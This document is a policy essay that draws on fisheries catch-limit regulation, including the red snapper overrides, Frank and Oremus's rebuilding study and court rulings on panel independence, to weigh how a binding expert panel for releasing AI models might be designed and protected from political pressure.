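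Stocks that several governments share are even harder to manage. North-east Atlantic mackerel is found in the waters of the EU, Britain, Norway, the Faroe Islands, Iceland and Greenland. For years these governments have broadly accepted the total catch advised by ICES but disagreed over how to divide it, so each has set its own quota, and together the quotas have far exceeded the total. For 2026, ICES advised a catch of no more than about 174,000 tonnes, 70% less than it advised for 2025. Britain, Norway, the Faroe Islands and Iceland then agreed, without the EU, to work from a total of about 299,000 tonnes, roughly 70% above the advice.

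A binding total catch limit would not have been enough to solve the mackerel problem, because somebody would also have needed the authority to divide it. In the United States, a council divides the catch and a federal agency can close the fishery. The mackerel states have no equivalent of either body.

Governments can reduce overfishing without a binding panel when they agree. Pacific bluefin tuna fell to historically low levels in 2009. The countries that fish for it adopted measures that sharply reduced the catch of young fish, and the stock reached its rebuilding target in 2024, a decade ahead of schedule. NOAA Fisheries credits the recovery to international cooperation and the sacrifices of fishing communities. The allowable catch for American fishermen was due to rise by 80% in 2025.

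### Comparing depleted stocks in the US and Europe

A decline in overfishing doesn't by itself show that binding limits caused it. Earlier research found that American stocks were growing, but it had no comparison group. In 2020, the fisheries scientist Ray Hilborn and colleagues studied stocks that supply about half the world's reported marine catch. They found that abundance was increasing on average where management was intensive, and that regions with less developed management had about three times the harvest rate and half the abundance. This is consistent with management working, but countries with strong fisheries agencies also tend to be richer, with better data and more alternatives for people who stop fishing.

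*Regulating Biological Resources* (Frank and Oremus, 2025) comes closest to an experiment. It studies the duty to rebuild overfished stocks, which Congress introduced in 1996. The EU had similar fish, boats and assessments but adopted nothing comparable until 2013, so depleted European stocks roughly show what might have happened to American ones without the law.

Frank and Oremus studied American fish stocks between 1990 and 2016 whose populations fell below their minimum, often half the level that supports the maximum sustainable yield, and that later entered a rebuilding plan. They compared these with 46 European stocks that had dropped below an equivalent threshold. They measured how each stock changed rather than how large it was at the start, so permanent differences between a cod stock in Maine and one in Scotland should cancel out, as should shocks that hit both sides of the Atlantic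 in the same year.

For the first five years, the two groups were hard to tell apart. Six to ten years after falling below the line, the American stocks weighed on average 52% more than they would have on the European path, or about 15,200 tonnes instead of 10,000. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to about 100%, so Frank and Oremus can be fairly confident that there was a gain but much less confident about its size.

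Frank and Oremus also compared American stocks before and after the law. Stocks that became depleted before 1989 then lost another 45% of their weight on average, while those depleted after 1995 gained 98%. For stocks depleted in both periods, they estimate that weight more than doubled relative to what happened the first time. This makes it less likely that depleted stocks simply recover on their own, though much else about fishing changed between the 1980s and the 2000s.

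Several checks support the main result. The recovery also appears in raw survey data, so it is unlikely to be a product of the assessment models. Conditions in American waters seem to have been getting worse for fish, so they are unlikely to explain the recovery. European stocks of the same species did not go into lasting decline when the American stocks entered rebuilding, which might have happened if European boats had caught more to replace the missing American catch. The result also does not depend on any single stock.

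Two findings are still reasons for caution about the mechanism. A rebuilding plan is supposed to work by reducing fishing mortality, the share of the population that boats remove each year. Across all the stocks, Frank and Oremus could not detect a difference in fishing mortality between the United States and Europe after depletion. When they left out New England, which has long had trouble with compliance, American fishing mortality fell by about 12% relative to Europe. That seems small beside a gain in weight of more than 50%. Suppose boats had been taking 20% of a stock each year and cut this by 12%, to 17.6%. After eight years there would be about 27% more fish than without the cut, before counting any extra young. The extra young could account for the rest of the gain, but so could some other favorable condition in American waters.

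The second finding concerns 20 American stocks that never got a rebuilding plan because scientists had not yet worked out what their minimum size should be. In hindsight, these stocks had also fallen below the minimum, and they recovered just as strongly as those with plans. Frank and Oremus attribute this to spillover. Most of the 20 either had little commercial value or lived among species with plans, so restrictions on those species protected them too. Catches of the 20 stocks fell sharply, which fits this explanation but would also fit a broader change in American fisheries that helped stocks with and without plans.

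On balance, the study is good evidence that a legal duty to rebuild depleted fish stocks, with scientific thresholds and deadlines, helped those stocks. For designers of binding systems, this suggests that a rule triggered by a measurement can change actual outcomes. But the duty dates from 1996, and the scientists' recommended catch was still advisory for the first ten years.

### What else changed in American fisheries

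Besides the ceiling on yearly catch limits, the 2006 amendments introduced the limits themselves, measures against overruns, and a two-year deadline for councils to put a rebuilding plan in place after a stock was declared overfished. These changes all arrived within a few years, so a national count can't show which of them reduced overfishing.

Some stocks went from having no catch limit to having one. In Frank and Oremus's data, a little over 60% of the stocks that had entered rebuilding by 2010 already had a catch limit in 2006, and over 80% had one by 2010. An advisory system that required a number for every stock might have produced some of the same benefit.

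The timing is some evidence that the amendments as a whole helped. When the limits became mandatory in 2010, those for depleted or rebuilding stocks dropped sharply, and the share of these limits that boats exceeded fell by half. The ceiling could well explain the lower limits, but it less obviously explains the fall in overruns. Lower limits are easier to exceed, so better monitoring and the prospect of a closed season or a deduction from the next year's catch probably mattered more for overruns. Frank and Oremus treat this evidence as descriptive because they had no comparison group for the 2010 change.

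Other evidence suggests the older law helped reduce overfishing. Before 1996, about half the American stocks in the sample were experiencing overfishing. By 2015 the share was 16.5%, which is higher than the official figures for similar years, though those cover a different set of stocks. In the late 1990s, catches did not consistently fall when a stock dropped below its minimum size. From 2000 onwards, they fell by 30% to 60% on average. This change began six years before Congress passed the ceiling and ten years before the new limits became mandatory.

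Many fisheries also adopted catch shares, which give each boat or group a fixed portion of the total allowed catch, so nobody has to race to catch fish before the season closes. Surveys and reporting improved. Growing imports held down prices and may have made some fishing less worthwhile.

A study might be able to isolate the ceiling's effect by comparing councils. The North Pacific council kept its catches within its scientists' recommendations long before the law required it, so the ceiling should have changed little there. Councils that had often exceeded the recommendations had to change course. If the ceiling itself reduced overfishing, overfishing should have fallen more in those councils after 2010, once the study controlled for stock condition, catch shares and data quality. With only eight councils, the result would be uncertain but more informative than the national count.

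Research on the high seas suggests that the effects of quotas may also vary by place because quotas work better when a stock is already badly depleted. Global Seafood Alliance's *A synthetic control approach to estimate the effect of total allowable catch* describes a comparison between stocks under a catch quota and "synthetic" stocks, which are predictions of what would have happened without one. Whether managers had introduced a quota to reduce fishing or to hold it steady made no detectable difference. If American limits work the same way, most of their benefit would come from the minority of stocks in serious trouble, and averages that include hundreds of healthy stocks would understate it.

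The American system as a whole, of which the binding ceiling is one part, reduced overfishing. The ceiling probably contributed, because it removed an option that councils had used and because limits fell when it took effect. But the American record is not evidence that an AI proposal would work if it copied only the ceiling, without the duty to measure, the deadlines and the penalties.

### Binding limits that were too high

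New England is the hardest case for supporters of the American rule. Its council has had the same ceiling as every other council, yet it now has to write rebuilding plans for all four of those cod stocks and end overfishing on two of them.

Poor compliance is part of the explanation. Between 2006 and 2016, New England had more catch overruns than any other region, and three-quarters of them were in stocks that were depleted or rebuilding. Across the country, stocks whose catches stayed within the limit tended to recover better. This is only a correlation, and slow recovery could partly cause the overruns, since a stock that fails to grow will have a tighter limit, which fishers find harder to stay within.

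But using the most recent estimates, Frank and Oremus found that some of New England's limits were above the maximum sustainable yield, which would have allowed overfishing even if every boat had obeyed. They suggest that scientists had overestimated the health of the stocks. The region's waters have also warmed quickly, which can make an old estimate of a stock's productivity wrong. When the estimate is too high, a binding rule doesn't protect the stock, because the council can legally allow the whole amount.

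Setting catch limits further below the maximum sustainable yield seems to help. Stocks with a larger gap between the two during the first five years of rebuilding tended to gain more weight afterwards. This is also a correlation, but one would expect it if assessments are sometimes far off.

In 2025 the fisheries scientist Rainer Froese and colleagues argued in *Science* that the scientific advice behind European catch limits was often too generous, adding to the usual complaint that ministers ignore good advice. In their case study of the western Baltic, where cod and herring have collapsed, they found that ICES had repeatedly overestimated how large stocks would be and forecast recoveries that did not happen. Ministers then set limits based on figures that were already too high. Froese and colleagues proposed a new, politically independent institution to estimate sustainable catches.

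The Baltic is one small sea under severe environmental stress, so it can't show that ICES is too optimistic everywhere. Forecasts for a collapsing stock are especially difficult because they assume that roughly normal numbers of young fish will survive, and in a collapse they often don't. But a 2024 study by Graham Edgar and colleagues suggests that the problem extends beyond the Baltic. It compared older and newer assessments of 230 fisheries around the world and found that the older estimates were fairly accurate for sustainably fished stocks but tended to be too high for overfished ones. If that is right, the estimates are least accurate for the stocks that most need limits.

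Independence would not automatically prevent forecasts of fish stocks from being too high. A scientist with complete job security can still use a model that assumes too many young fish will survive. It might help to routinely compare past forecasts with what later happened, and to set a larger buffer for any stock whose forecasts have been persistently too high. A panel that sets binding limits needs this check more than an advisory panel does, because decision-makers can't exceed a binding limit they suspect is too low, and they will be under pressure to allow the full catch even when they suspect the limit is too high.

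### Catch given up through caution

The opposite complaint is that binding limits make managers too careful. According to a Congressional Research Service summary of his testimony, Hilborn told Congress that 77% of American stocks were underfished, meaning that boats took less than the stock could sustain. Hilborn estimated that the country lost between 30% and 48% of its potential yield to underfishing. It lost only 1% to 3% to overfishing, because the 22% of stocks that were overfished belonged to relatively small fisheries. If precautionary rules caused most of the underfishing, the United States would be giving up a great deal of food to prevent a small loss.

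The size of the gap doesn't show that the rules caused it, though. Hilborn acknowledged other reasons, such as a lack of buyers. The Congressional Research Service adds that a fleet usually makes the most profit by fishing less than it would need to for the largest catch, since the last few tonnes are expensive to find.

Oremus, Frank and colleagues tested the complaint in a 2023 paper in *Science*. According to the University of Delaware, they examined two decades of data on 170 stocks that provide 85% of American commercial landings, and found that the law was not the constraint on most of the fisheries. They recommended that anyone worried about lost revenue look at the few valuable stocks where limits do restrict catches, for reasons that differ by stock.

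One of those reasons is that different species swim together, so boats may have to stop fishing for a plentiful species once they have used up their allowance of a scarce one caught in the same nets. According to a 2016 assessment, rules meant to protect other species had greatly reduced catches of chilipepper rockfish, which never had a rebuilding plan. The same spillover that limited fishermen's catches helped the 20 stocks without plans.

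Fishermen also shift their effort to other stocks. When more stocks in a region entered rebuilding or fell below their minimum size, related stocks nearby declined by up to 8%, and catches of them appeared to rise, though the catch estimate is imprecise. American fish imports roughly doubled between 1990 and 2016. Frank and Oremus can't tie the imports to particular rebuilding plans, but some of the fishing the law prevented at home may have moved abroad, where limits could be weaker.

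For most of the stocks that recovered, the gains from rebuilding seem to have outweighed the sacrifice. Frank and Oremus used three methods to estimate what 27 rebuilt stocks would have earned without the law, counting a dollar next year as worth about 5% less than a dollar today. Under each method, at least 69% of the stocks earned more with rebuilding. Catches rose by about 37% in the first year after officials declared a stock rebuilt. These calculations leave out stocks that never recovered, whose fishermen may have borne the cost without any benefit.

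The losses from catch limits also come years before the gains. Where a rebuilding plan was due to last more than ten years, catches were about 63% lower six to ten years after the stock became depleted. A boat owner might not stay in business that long. The Congressional Research Service points out that the people who accept the cuts have few guarantees of sharing in the recovery, because most have no firm claim to the fish. This helps explain why the rules remain contentious even where they work. Congress has tried and failed to renew the Act since 2013, and competing bills differ over whether to loosen the rebuilding requirements.

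## Preparing for conflict between scientists and decision-makers

Before the 2006 amendments, the scientists' recommended catch was advisory, and a council that disliked it could ignore it. The amendments made it a ceiling. Since then, anyone who wants a higher catch has had to get the scientists' recommendation changed, find a way around it or change the law, and people have tried all three. The councils have mostly kept to the ceiling. The two boldest attempts to get around it, in 2017 and 2026, came from the federal department responsible for enforcing it.

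### Why a binding number attracts pressure

Principal–agent theory studies what happens when one party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent, who knows more about it and may want something different. For example, a patient is the principal when asking a surgeon whether to have an operation. Because the principal can't easily judge the work, it tries to pick agents who share its aims, monitors them, rewards or punishes them, and sets procedures for them to follow. Monitoring takes a lot of effort, and in 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz pointed out that legislatures often prefer to wait for people harmed by an agency to complain ("fire alarms") rather than inspect the agency's work themselves ("police patrols").

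Before 2006, a scientific committee acted only as its council's agent. Congress then also gave the committee the job of restraining the council, but let the council keep many of its powers over the committee.

Suppose a fishery council wants a catch of 1,000 tonnes and its scientists recommend 800. If the recommendation is advisory, the council sets 1,000, and persuading the scientists to say 900 would not increase the catch. If the recommendation is a binding cap, the catch is 800, and each tonne the scientists add, up to 1,000, is another tonne to sell. The council then has a reason to press them for a higher number. It would have no such reason if they recommended 1,200, because it doesn't want to catch that much.

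Conflict is therefore likely to be concentrated in the fisheries where the ceiling limits the catch, which seem to be a minority. An AI panel might similarly approve one model after another without dispute, then face enormous pressure the first time it refuses one. Years without conflict would be little evidence that the panel could withstand that pressure.

### The scientific committees after 2006

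In a 2013 study, the economist Scott Crosson, who sat on one of the scientific committees, applied principal–agent theory to the 2006 change. He found that councils still chose the committees' members and set their agendas.

Only 19% of one committee's 2006 members were still serving five years later, compared with 82% on another. At a steady rate, the first committee would have lost about 28% of its remaining original members each year, and the second about 4%. High turnover could result from a council removing scientists whose advice it disliked, but it could also result from the new law, because committees now needed people who could calculate catch limits. Low turnover doesn't prove independence, since a council has no reason to replace scientists it agrees with. An outsider would need to know why each member left to tell these explanations apart.

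Stocks that nobody had assessed were an obvious source of conflict, since the rules for them implied cuts of 25% to 50% or more. Fishermen were being asked to give up income because scientists lacked information, which is harder to accept than a cut that follows a survey showing too few fish. In 2010, the trade magazine National Fisherman published a complaint about the committees' new power. According to *Avoiding Political Science*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, the complaint was that committee members lacked detailed working knowledge of the stocks and fisheries, although one decision could affect millions of dollars and thousands of jobs.

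Some councils sent recommendations back to their scientists, but Crosson concluded that the councils did not override the scientists. Crosson was a committee member who knew the process well but may have been inclined to view it favorably. The five-year comparison ended in 2011, the deadline for having limits in place everywhere, so it could not show whether councils would wear their scientists down over a longer period.

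### How a council can influence its scientists

The choice of members affects a committee's independence as well as its expertise. The Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council (2019) compared the committees and found that federal and state employees generally made up the majority. Its own committee had the highest share of academics, at 75%, and only it and the Caribbean committee had no state agency representative. Each state's chief fisheries official, or a deputy, sits on the council, so a state scientist may be setting a ceiling for their own boss. Academics avoid that problem, but some depend on research grants from the industry. A mixed committee at least makes it less likely that one employer can influence most of the votes.

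A council can also comply with a limit that doesn't count much of the harm. Off the southern Atlantic coast, for example, anglers fishing for other species also hook red snapper, which they must release when the season is closed. NOAA estimates that about a quarter of the released fish die. These deaths account for most of the fishing mortality, and recreational anglers caused about 98% of them from 2021 to 2023. But the annual limit covers the fish that people land, and the plan doesn't limit deaths after release. Commercial fishers and fish buyers argued in court that this omission was illegal and could lead to overfishing, but a federal appeals court rejected their claim, as reported in Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Red Snapper Management Plan*. A limit on releasing AI models would have a similar gap if it ignored models that a company used only internally.

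Asking the scientists to reconsider is a more direct approach. In November 2019 members of the New England council's groundfish committee discussed sending some recommendations back. Fishing industry advisers had complained that low quotas for Gulf of Maine cod didn't match what fishermen saw on the water. Two days after the meeting, the council's executive director, Nies (2019), in *Remand of an ABC to the Scientific and Statistical Committee*, reminded members that they could return a recommendation only if:

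- the scientists had not followed the council's terms of reference;
- the materials given to them contained an error or omission;
- they had made a factual error in their calculations; or
- they had not followed their own operating procedures.

Members who wanted a number reopened had to be ready to explain which of these applied. The list does not include economic hardship or disagreement with fishermen's experience. It leaves some room for pressure, because the council writes the terms of reference and an "omission" could mean almost any data that somebody wishes the scientists had considered. But an objector must identify a mistake, which other people can then check.

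Councils can also renegotiate the control rule, and sometimes they should. Before the South Atlantic rule changed in 2022, the South Atlantic Fishery Management Council argued that a stock's condition should affect the council's tolerance for risk rather than the scientists' estimate of uncertainty. In October 2016 its scientists agreed and recommended taking stock status out of their part of the rule, which moved one reason for caution from the scientists to the council.

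Scientists must apply the council's risk policy, as the Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council's *Omnibus Risk Policy Framework* confirms. A council can therefore raise a whole set of catches by changing that policy, without disputing a single estimate. The change is easier to defend if the council makes it for every stock in advance, after simulations like those the Mid-Atlantic council commissioned, than for one stock after an unwelcome result.

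### The 2017 Gulf red snapper season

The ceiling restrains the councils, but the Commerce Department, NOAA's parent agency, controls when federal waters are open. In June 2017 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross extended the Gulf of Mexico red snapper season for private anglers from three days to 42. The catch limit formally remained in force, but the department knew anglers would exceed it.

The anglers had a real grievance. A decade earlier they could fish for more than six months of the year. As the stock recovered, they caught more and larger fish each day and used up their share sooner. The Gulf states then opened their own waters for longer, and because the catch there counted against the same limit, the federal season became even shorter. Commercial boats, which had individual quotas, benefited much more from the recovery. The value of their red snapper landings rose from $10 million in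 2007 to nearly $30 million in 2015.

In return for the extra days, Ross got all five Gulf states to agree to a common summer season, and Florida and Alabama gave up their autumn seasons. NOAA Fisheries (formally NMFS) explained in its *Revised 2017 Recreational Fishing Season for Red Snapper Private Angling Component* (2017) that the dispute with the states threatened the whole management system. It also admitted that private anglers would "substantially exceed" their annual limit and that the extension might delay the stock's recovery by up to six years. The Secretary had decided that this was "a risk worth taking". The agency skipped the usual public comment period, partly on the ground that vacationing anglers needed time to make plans.

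Internal memos showed another motive. E&E News reported in December 2017 that Earl Comstock, the department's policy director, had warned Ross to expect overfishing of up to 40% if he lengthened the season. Comstock also expected a lawsuit, but he recommended the extension because it would "put the ball squarely in the court of Congress", which might then loosen the law and give the states more power. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Overfishing of Gulf Red Snapper Likely After Feds Extend Season* (2017) projected that combined commercial and recreational landings that year would be at least 37% above the legal amount.

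Two environmental groups, Ocean Conservancy and the Environmental Defense Fund, sued in July. By October the season was over, and government lawyers could argue that the case no longer mattered. The dispute ended when the government promised not to extend the 2018 season beyond what the science warranted, as FERN's *U.S. agrees not to extend Gulf snapper season in court order* describes. The lawsuit may well have protected fish in 2018, but it came too late to prevent the catch in the season it challenged.

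Supporters of longer seasons also sought a new estimate of the stock. Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama secured federal money for a $12 million count of Gulf red snapper by 21 scientists, led by Greg Stunz of Texas A&M University, Corpus Christi. Critics doubted the count's independence because Stunz directed a research centre that began with a $500,000 donation from the Coastal Conservation Association, an anglers' group that wanted to change the fisheries law. Stunz replied that the team held a wide range of views on managing the fish.

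In 2021 the team reported about 110 million red snapper, roughly three times the earlier estimate. The council's scientists then raised the overfishing limit from 15.5 million pounds to 25.6 million, but the acceptable biological catch only from 15.1 million to 15.4 million. The buffer between the two grew from about 3% to 40%. The new count could affect the binding limit only through the scientific committee, which decided how much weight to give it. Without that step, politicians could have commissioned a second estimate and used whichever one was higher.

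### The 2026 South Atlantic permits

In an April 2025 executive order on seafood, President Trump directed the Commerce Department to reduce the regulatory burden on fishing and expand its use of exempted fishing permits. These permits waive fishing rules for limited purposes, such as testing equipment or collecting data. A year later the department used these permits to open a long season for red snapper in the South Atlantic, where five assessments since 2008 had all found the stock overfished and subject to overfishing.

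The department issued permits to Florida, Georgia, South Carolina and North Carolina in early May 2026. Each state planned to test data collection methods during a fishing season of 39 days in Florida or 62 days in the other three states, up from two days in 2025. The permits exempted anglers from the regulation that sets their annual catch limit.

The agency's rules require permit applicants to state how many fish they expect people to take. In *Southeastern Fisheries Association v. Lutnick* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia said that officials asked the states to "throw out a number" and all four refused. Florida called even an estimate "inappropriate and unnecessary", and Georgia feared that the agency would use the figure "punitively to shorten the requested season". The states distrusted the federal survey of anglers' catches, which the agency considers the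 best information available, but the agency granted the permits even though the states offered no estimate of their own.

Commercial fishermen and their trade groups sued on 5 May. On 21 May, the day before Florida's season was due to open, Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked all four permits while the case continued. The states had argued that a longer season would spread the same fishing over more days. Ocean Conservancy had pointed out to the agency that the catch would stay within the limit only if the daily catch rate fell to less than 5% of its 2025 level, and that none of the studies the states cited showed a drop close to that size. The agency approved the permits without answering the objection.

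The judge found that the agency had probably acted unlawfully, both by ignoring this evidence and by accepting incomplete applications. He also doubted that Congress had meant research permits to provide an "escape hatch" from the duty to prevent overfishing. The agency's past practice supported his view, since its 2013 and 2018 red snapper permits required participants to stop fishing once anglers as a whole reached their quota.

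Many anglers were furious. 106.9 The Fox's *Fishermen prepared for the longest red snapper season in recent memory* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Florida wildlife officials blamed a "rogue federal judge". Some of the fishermen who sued received threats after Governor Ron DeSantis falsely accused them of trying to take the whole quota. The story also shows why scientists struggle to persuade anglers. One group hooked about a dozen red snapper within 40 minutes of reaching a reef, and a charter operator said she had never seen an unhealthy stock. Scientists reply that most of these fish are young and have not reached their reproductive peak, which anglers can't tell from how quickly the fish bite.

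The agency rescinded the permits on 26 June, according to NOAA Fisheries' *South Atlantic Red Snapper State Data Collection and Management Exempted Fishing Permits*. Florida, Georgia and South Carolina then applied for a 31-day season in October, according to the Coastal Conservation Association's *Public Comment Period Now Open on Proposals to Improve Management* (2026). In September the agency approved 14 days for Florida, from 9 to 22 October, as reported in WFTV's *New permit allows 14-day Atlantic red snapper harvest off Florida* (2026). That was a little over a third of the days Florida was first granted, but seven times the length of the 2025 season.

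The lawsuit worked as a fire alarm because the commercial fishermen depended on the same stock, learned of the permits at once and could show a judge how overfishing would harm them. The scientific committee did not have to defend its own number.

### Cutting the budget or changing the law

A government can also reduce conflict with scientists by employing fewer of them. In early 2025 the Trump administration dismissed hundreds of recently hired NOAA employees, and many others took offers to leave. Such cuts may be unrelated to any particular catch limit, but they can still weaken the surveys and assessments used to set all of them.

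How a cut to the survey budget affects catches depends on the control rule. The Pacific council's growing buffer gives fishermen a reason to defend that budget. Where the rule relies on past catches, the industry has less to lose from a cut, and a stock could decline for years before anyone had grounds to lower its catch limit.

Changing the law is slower. In a 2014 report, the Congressional Research Service counted more than 30 bills to amend the fisheries act over three Congresses. In December 2017, six months after Ross extended the Gulf season, a House committee approved an overhaul of the act and a separate bill to let states set red snapper seasons up to 25 miles into the Gulf. The committee's chairman, Rob Bishop, blamed a "perfect storm of bad science and too-rigid management practices". The recreational fishing law Congress passed in 2018 left the scientists' ceiling in place. The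 Gulf states gained more control over private anglers' seasons, but within a federal catch limit.

Elected legislators should be able to change a limit they think is wrong, and having to pass a law makes them do so in public. Comstock's plan was more troubling because the department meant to break the existing rule and use the resulting dispute to get a new one.

### Canada, where the minister decides

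Canada's fisheries minister receives scientific advice but makes the final decision on catches. In 1989, scientists advised that keeping to the government's own target fishing rate for northern cod, off Newfoundland and Labrador, would require a catch limit of 125,000 tonnes. The government feared the effect on jobs and set the limit at 235,000 tonnes. It reduced the limit slowly over the next few years, then closed the fishery in July 1992 after the stock collapsed. About 30,000 people lost their work.

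A binding limit would have forced a much larger cut in 1989, but it might not have saved the cod. Scientists had overestimated the stock for much of the 1980s, partly because trawlers could still find dense groups of fish as the total number fell. For most of that decade, a minister who followed the advice exactly would still have allowed too much fishing.

In a 1997 journal article, the scientists Jeffrey Hutchings, Carl Walters and Richard Haedrich accused the Canadian fisheries department of suppressing scientific uncertainty and dissent. They cited its reprimand of Ransom Myers, a government scientist who had publicly blamed overfishing for the cod collapse when official explanations emphasised seals and the environment. Department officials disputed their account in the same journal. Hutchings and his colleagues wanted a politically independent body to provide scientific advice, and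 Canadian scientists have renewed that call in recent years.

The dispute shows, as the tonnage example does not, that a minister who can ignore advice still has a reason to influence it, because overruling scientists in public is embarrassing. People who want a higher catch press for a higher number under a binding rule, but under an advisory one the pressure may fall on what the scientists are allowed to say, which outsiders will find harder to detect. So keeping an AI panel advisory would not necessarily protect its scientists from interference, especially if they worked for the department they advised.

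### Safeguards that worked

Narrow rules for reopening scientific advice are probably the easiest safeguard to copy. The Mid-Atlantic scientists reconsider a recommendation only if there are new data or an error. This protects them from an angry council repeating the same request, but still lets them correct mistakes.

A rule for reconsidering limits still needs careful wording. In January 2013 the Mid-Atlantic council asked its scientists to reconsider the limit of 4.5 million pounds for black sea bass, which had no accepted assessment. The scientists found no new information to justify moving the stock to a better-understood category, but they raised the limit to 5.5 million pounds. In 2015 they revised it again because a new method had become available for stocks of that kind, which makes the second change easier to defend. A rule for an AI panel could require anyone who asks for reconsideration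 to submit the new evidence publicly, and require the panel to explain how much of any change came from that evidence.

Officials should also have to give their reasons when they act. In the South Atlantic case, the government submitted a fuller explanation of the permits almost three weeks after issuing the first permit. The judge refused to consider it, because American courts review an agency's decision on the grounds it gave at the time. That rule makes it risky for an agency to approve something first and look for a justification after someone sues.

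The timing of a legal challenge mattered just as much. In 2017 the department announced the longer Gulf season two days before it began, and the season ended before a court ruled. In 2026 the states had applied months earlier, so opponents had already put their evidence on record and could get a ruling before fishing began. A similar waiting period between a decision to exceed an AI limit and the model's release would give a court time to rule while the decision could still be reversed.

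It may also be better to write an override into the law than to leave officials to invent one. Congress gave nobody an express power to set aside the scientists' ceiling for the anglers' benefit, so the Commerce Department got around it with season dates in 2017 and research permits in 2026. The law could name the official who may use the override, require a published estimate of the extra harm, and make the override expire after a fixed period. Ross met much of that standard by admitting the likely overrun and the six-year delay, but he still went ahead, so disclosure alone is a weak deterrent. A legislature could allow one override and require its own vote before the next.

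## Giving the panel legal force and secure membership

In the United States, a political override of the panel's decisions may be legally necessary as well as prudent. Recent Supreme Court decisions let scientists set binding limits for private companies, but generally only if a politically accountable official can reverse their decisions or dismiss them. Congress could therefore give a panel binding authority or independence, but would struggle to give it both. European Union law restricts an expert body's discretion more than its members' job security. Britain's Parliament can grant both discretion and job security, but a later Parliament can revoke them.

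### A medical panel that binds insurers

The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force consists of 16 volunteer experts who grade services such as cancer screenings. Its grades were only advice until the Affordable Care Act of 2010 required most health insurers to cover, at no cost to the patient, any service graded A or B. Braidwood Management, a wellness business that insures about 70 employees, objected to covering some of these services and argued in court that the members' appointment by the health secretary was unconstitutional.

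Under the Constitution, the President must nominate "principal officers" and the Senate must confirm them. Congress may let a department head appoint "inferior officers", whose work a Senate-confirmed official directs and supervises. People who only give advice are not officers. Both sides agreed that Congress had turned the task force's members into officers when it made their grades binding, and disagreed only about which kind.

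In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the members were inferior officers, for two reasons. The secretary can dismiss them at will, since no law says otherwise. He can also review a new grade and block it during the year or more before it binds insurers. The Court explained that the power to dismiss could be enough to stop a grade, because the secretary could ask the members to reconsider, replace those who refused, and ask the new members to change it.

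The 2010 law also requires members to be "independent and, to the extent practicable, not subject to political pressure". The Court held that this does not protect them from dismissal, because Congress must use very clear language to restrict a power to remove officials. It read "independent" mainly as an instruction not to act for the universities, hospitals and professional associations that members come from. If an AI bill merely called its panel independent, members would therefore have to act independently of their employers, but the secretary could still dismiss them.

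The Court approved of a structure in which an "impartial decision by a panel of experts" comes first and an accountable official has final authority. The official need not review every decision but must have the power to. An AI panel's limit could therefore take effect automatically unless a cabinet secretary set it aside.

It is less clear whether the secretary needs both the power to remove members and the power to review their decisions. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the justices did not explain how the two interact. In 2021 the justices accepted patent judges who could be dismissed only for good cause, as long as a superior could review their decisions. That ruling might allow an AI panel whose members have secure posts and whose risk limits can be reviewed, although a 2026 decision has made this more doubtful.

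A panel's failure to act could also matter. Braidwood complained that the secretary could block an A or B grade but couldn't order one. The Court was less concerned about this, partly because insurers can still choose whether to cover a service that the task force declines to recommend. Under a licensing law, however, an AI company could not release a model until the panel approved it, and a secretary who could only cancel approvals could do nothing if the panel failed to act. Congress could avoid this problem by letting the secretary grant an approval that the panel had refused or delayed.

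### A panel that no official can overrule

If nobody could overrule the panel, its members would be principal officers, and the President and Senate would have to choose them. Until recently, Congress could have protected them from dismissal, as it had protected members of the Federal Trade Commission, whom a President could legally remove only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired two commissioners, including Rebecca Slaughter, on the grounds that keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

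On 29 June 2026, six Supreme Court justices ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the protection was unconstitutional. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had upheld it. Courts had at first applied that precedent broadly to protect members of other boards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

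The majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power because it writes binding rules, enforces them and sues companies. In their view, those who exercise that power must answer to the President, so that voters know whom to blame. They also doubted that independence takes politics out of regulation, since an agency free of the President may become more obedient to Congress. In a separate opinion, Justice Gorsuch added that policymaking by experts "almost always requires tradeoffs between competing values". He observed that William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, seems to have got the job mainly through party loyalty.

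An AI panel whose number bound companies would probably be exercising executive power too. The Court left three possible exceptions open, but none of them would help such a panel much:

- The Federal Reserve may be different because it follows the tradition of the country's first national banks. A new AI panel has no such history, so the economic case for copying central banks doesn't bring their legal status with it.
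- The Court did not decide whether Congress can protect the judges of specialised bodies such as the Tax Court. An AI panel that set general limits would not look much like a court.
- Congress may create independent bodies to help with its own work, including by investigating and reporting. An AI panel of this kind could have secure members, but it could not bind companies.

A 1985 budget law required the President to make spending cuts calculated in a report by the Comptroller General, who runs Congress's audit office. The Supreme Court struck down that arrangement in 1986 because an official whom Congress could remove was in effect carrying out the law. An AI panel that answered to Congress would have a similar problem if a regulator had to obey its findings.

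Protection from dismissal can be valuable where it is still valid. On the day of the *Slaughter* decision, the Court also ruled on Trump's attempt to fire a Federal Reserve official for cause. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the Court found the administration had not given her a chance to argue her case.

Congress therefore has roughly three options for a federal panel:

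| Panel's power | Who appoints members | Can the law restrict dismissal? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | Whoever the law names | Probably |
| Sets limits that an official can review | A department head, if the law allows it | Doubtful |
| Sets limits that nobody in government can overrule | The President, with the Senate's consent | Almost certainly not |

State legislatures have more freedom, because these rules apply to federal officers. California or New York could perhaps give a state panel final authority and its members secure terms, if the state's constitution allowed it and no federal law displaced state rules on AI.

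### What the courts did to the fishery councils

The fishery councils have also faced this test. Besides proposing catch limits, a council could stop the Commerce Secretary from restricting who may fish in a fishery, handing its management to a state, or repealing a management plan. Two fishermen who objected to new limits on summer flounder, scup and black sea bass argued that these vetoes made the council members officers who had not been properly appointed.

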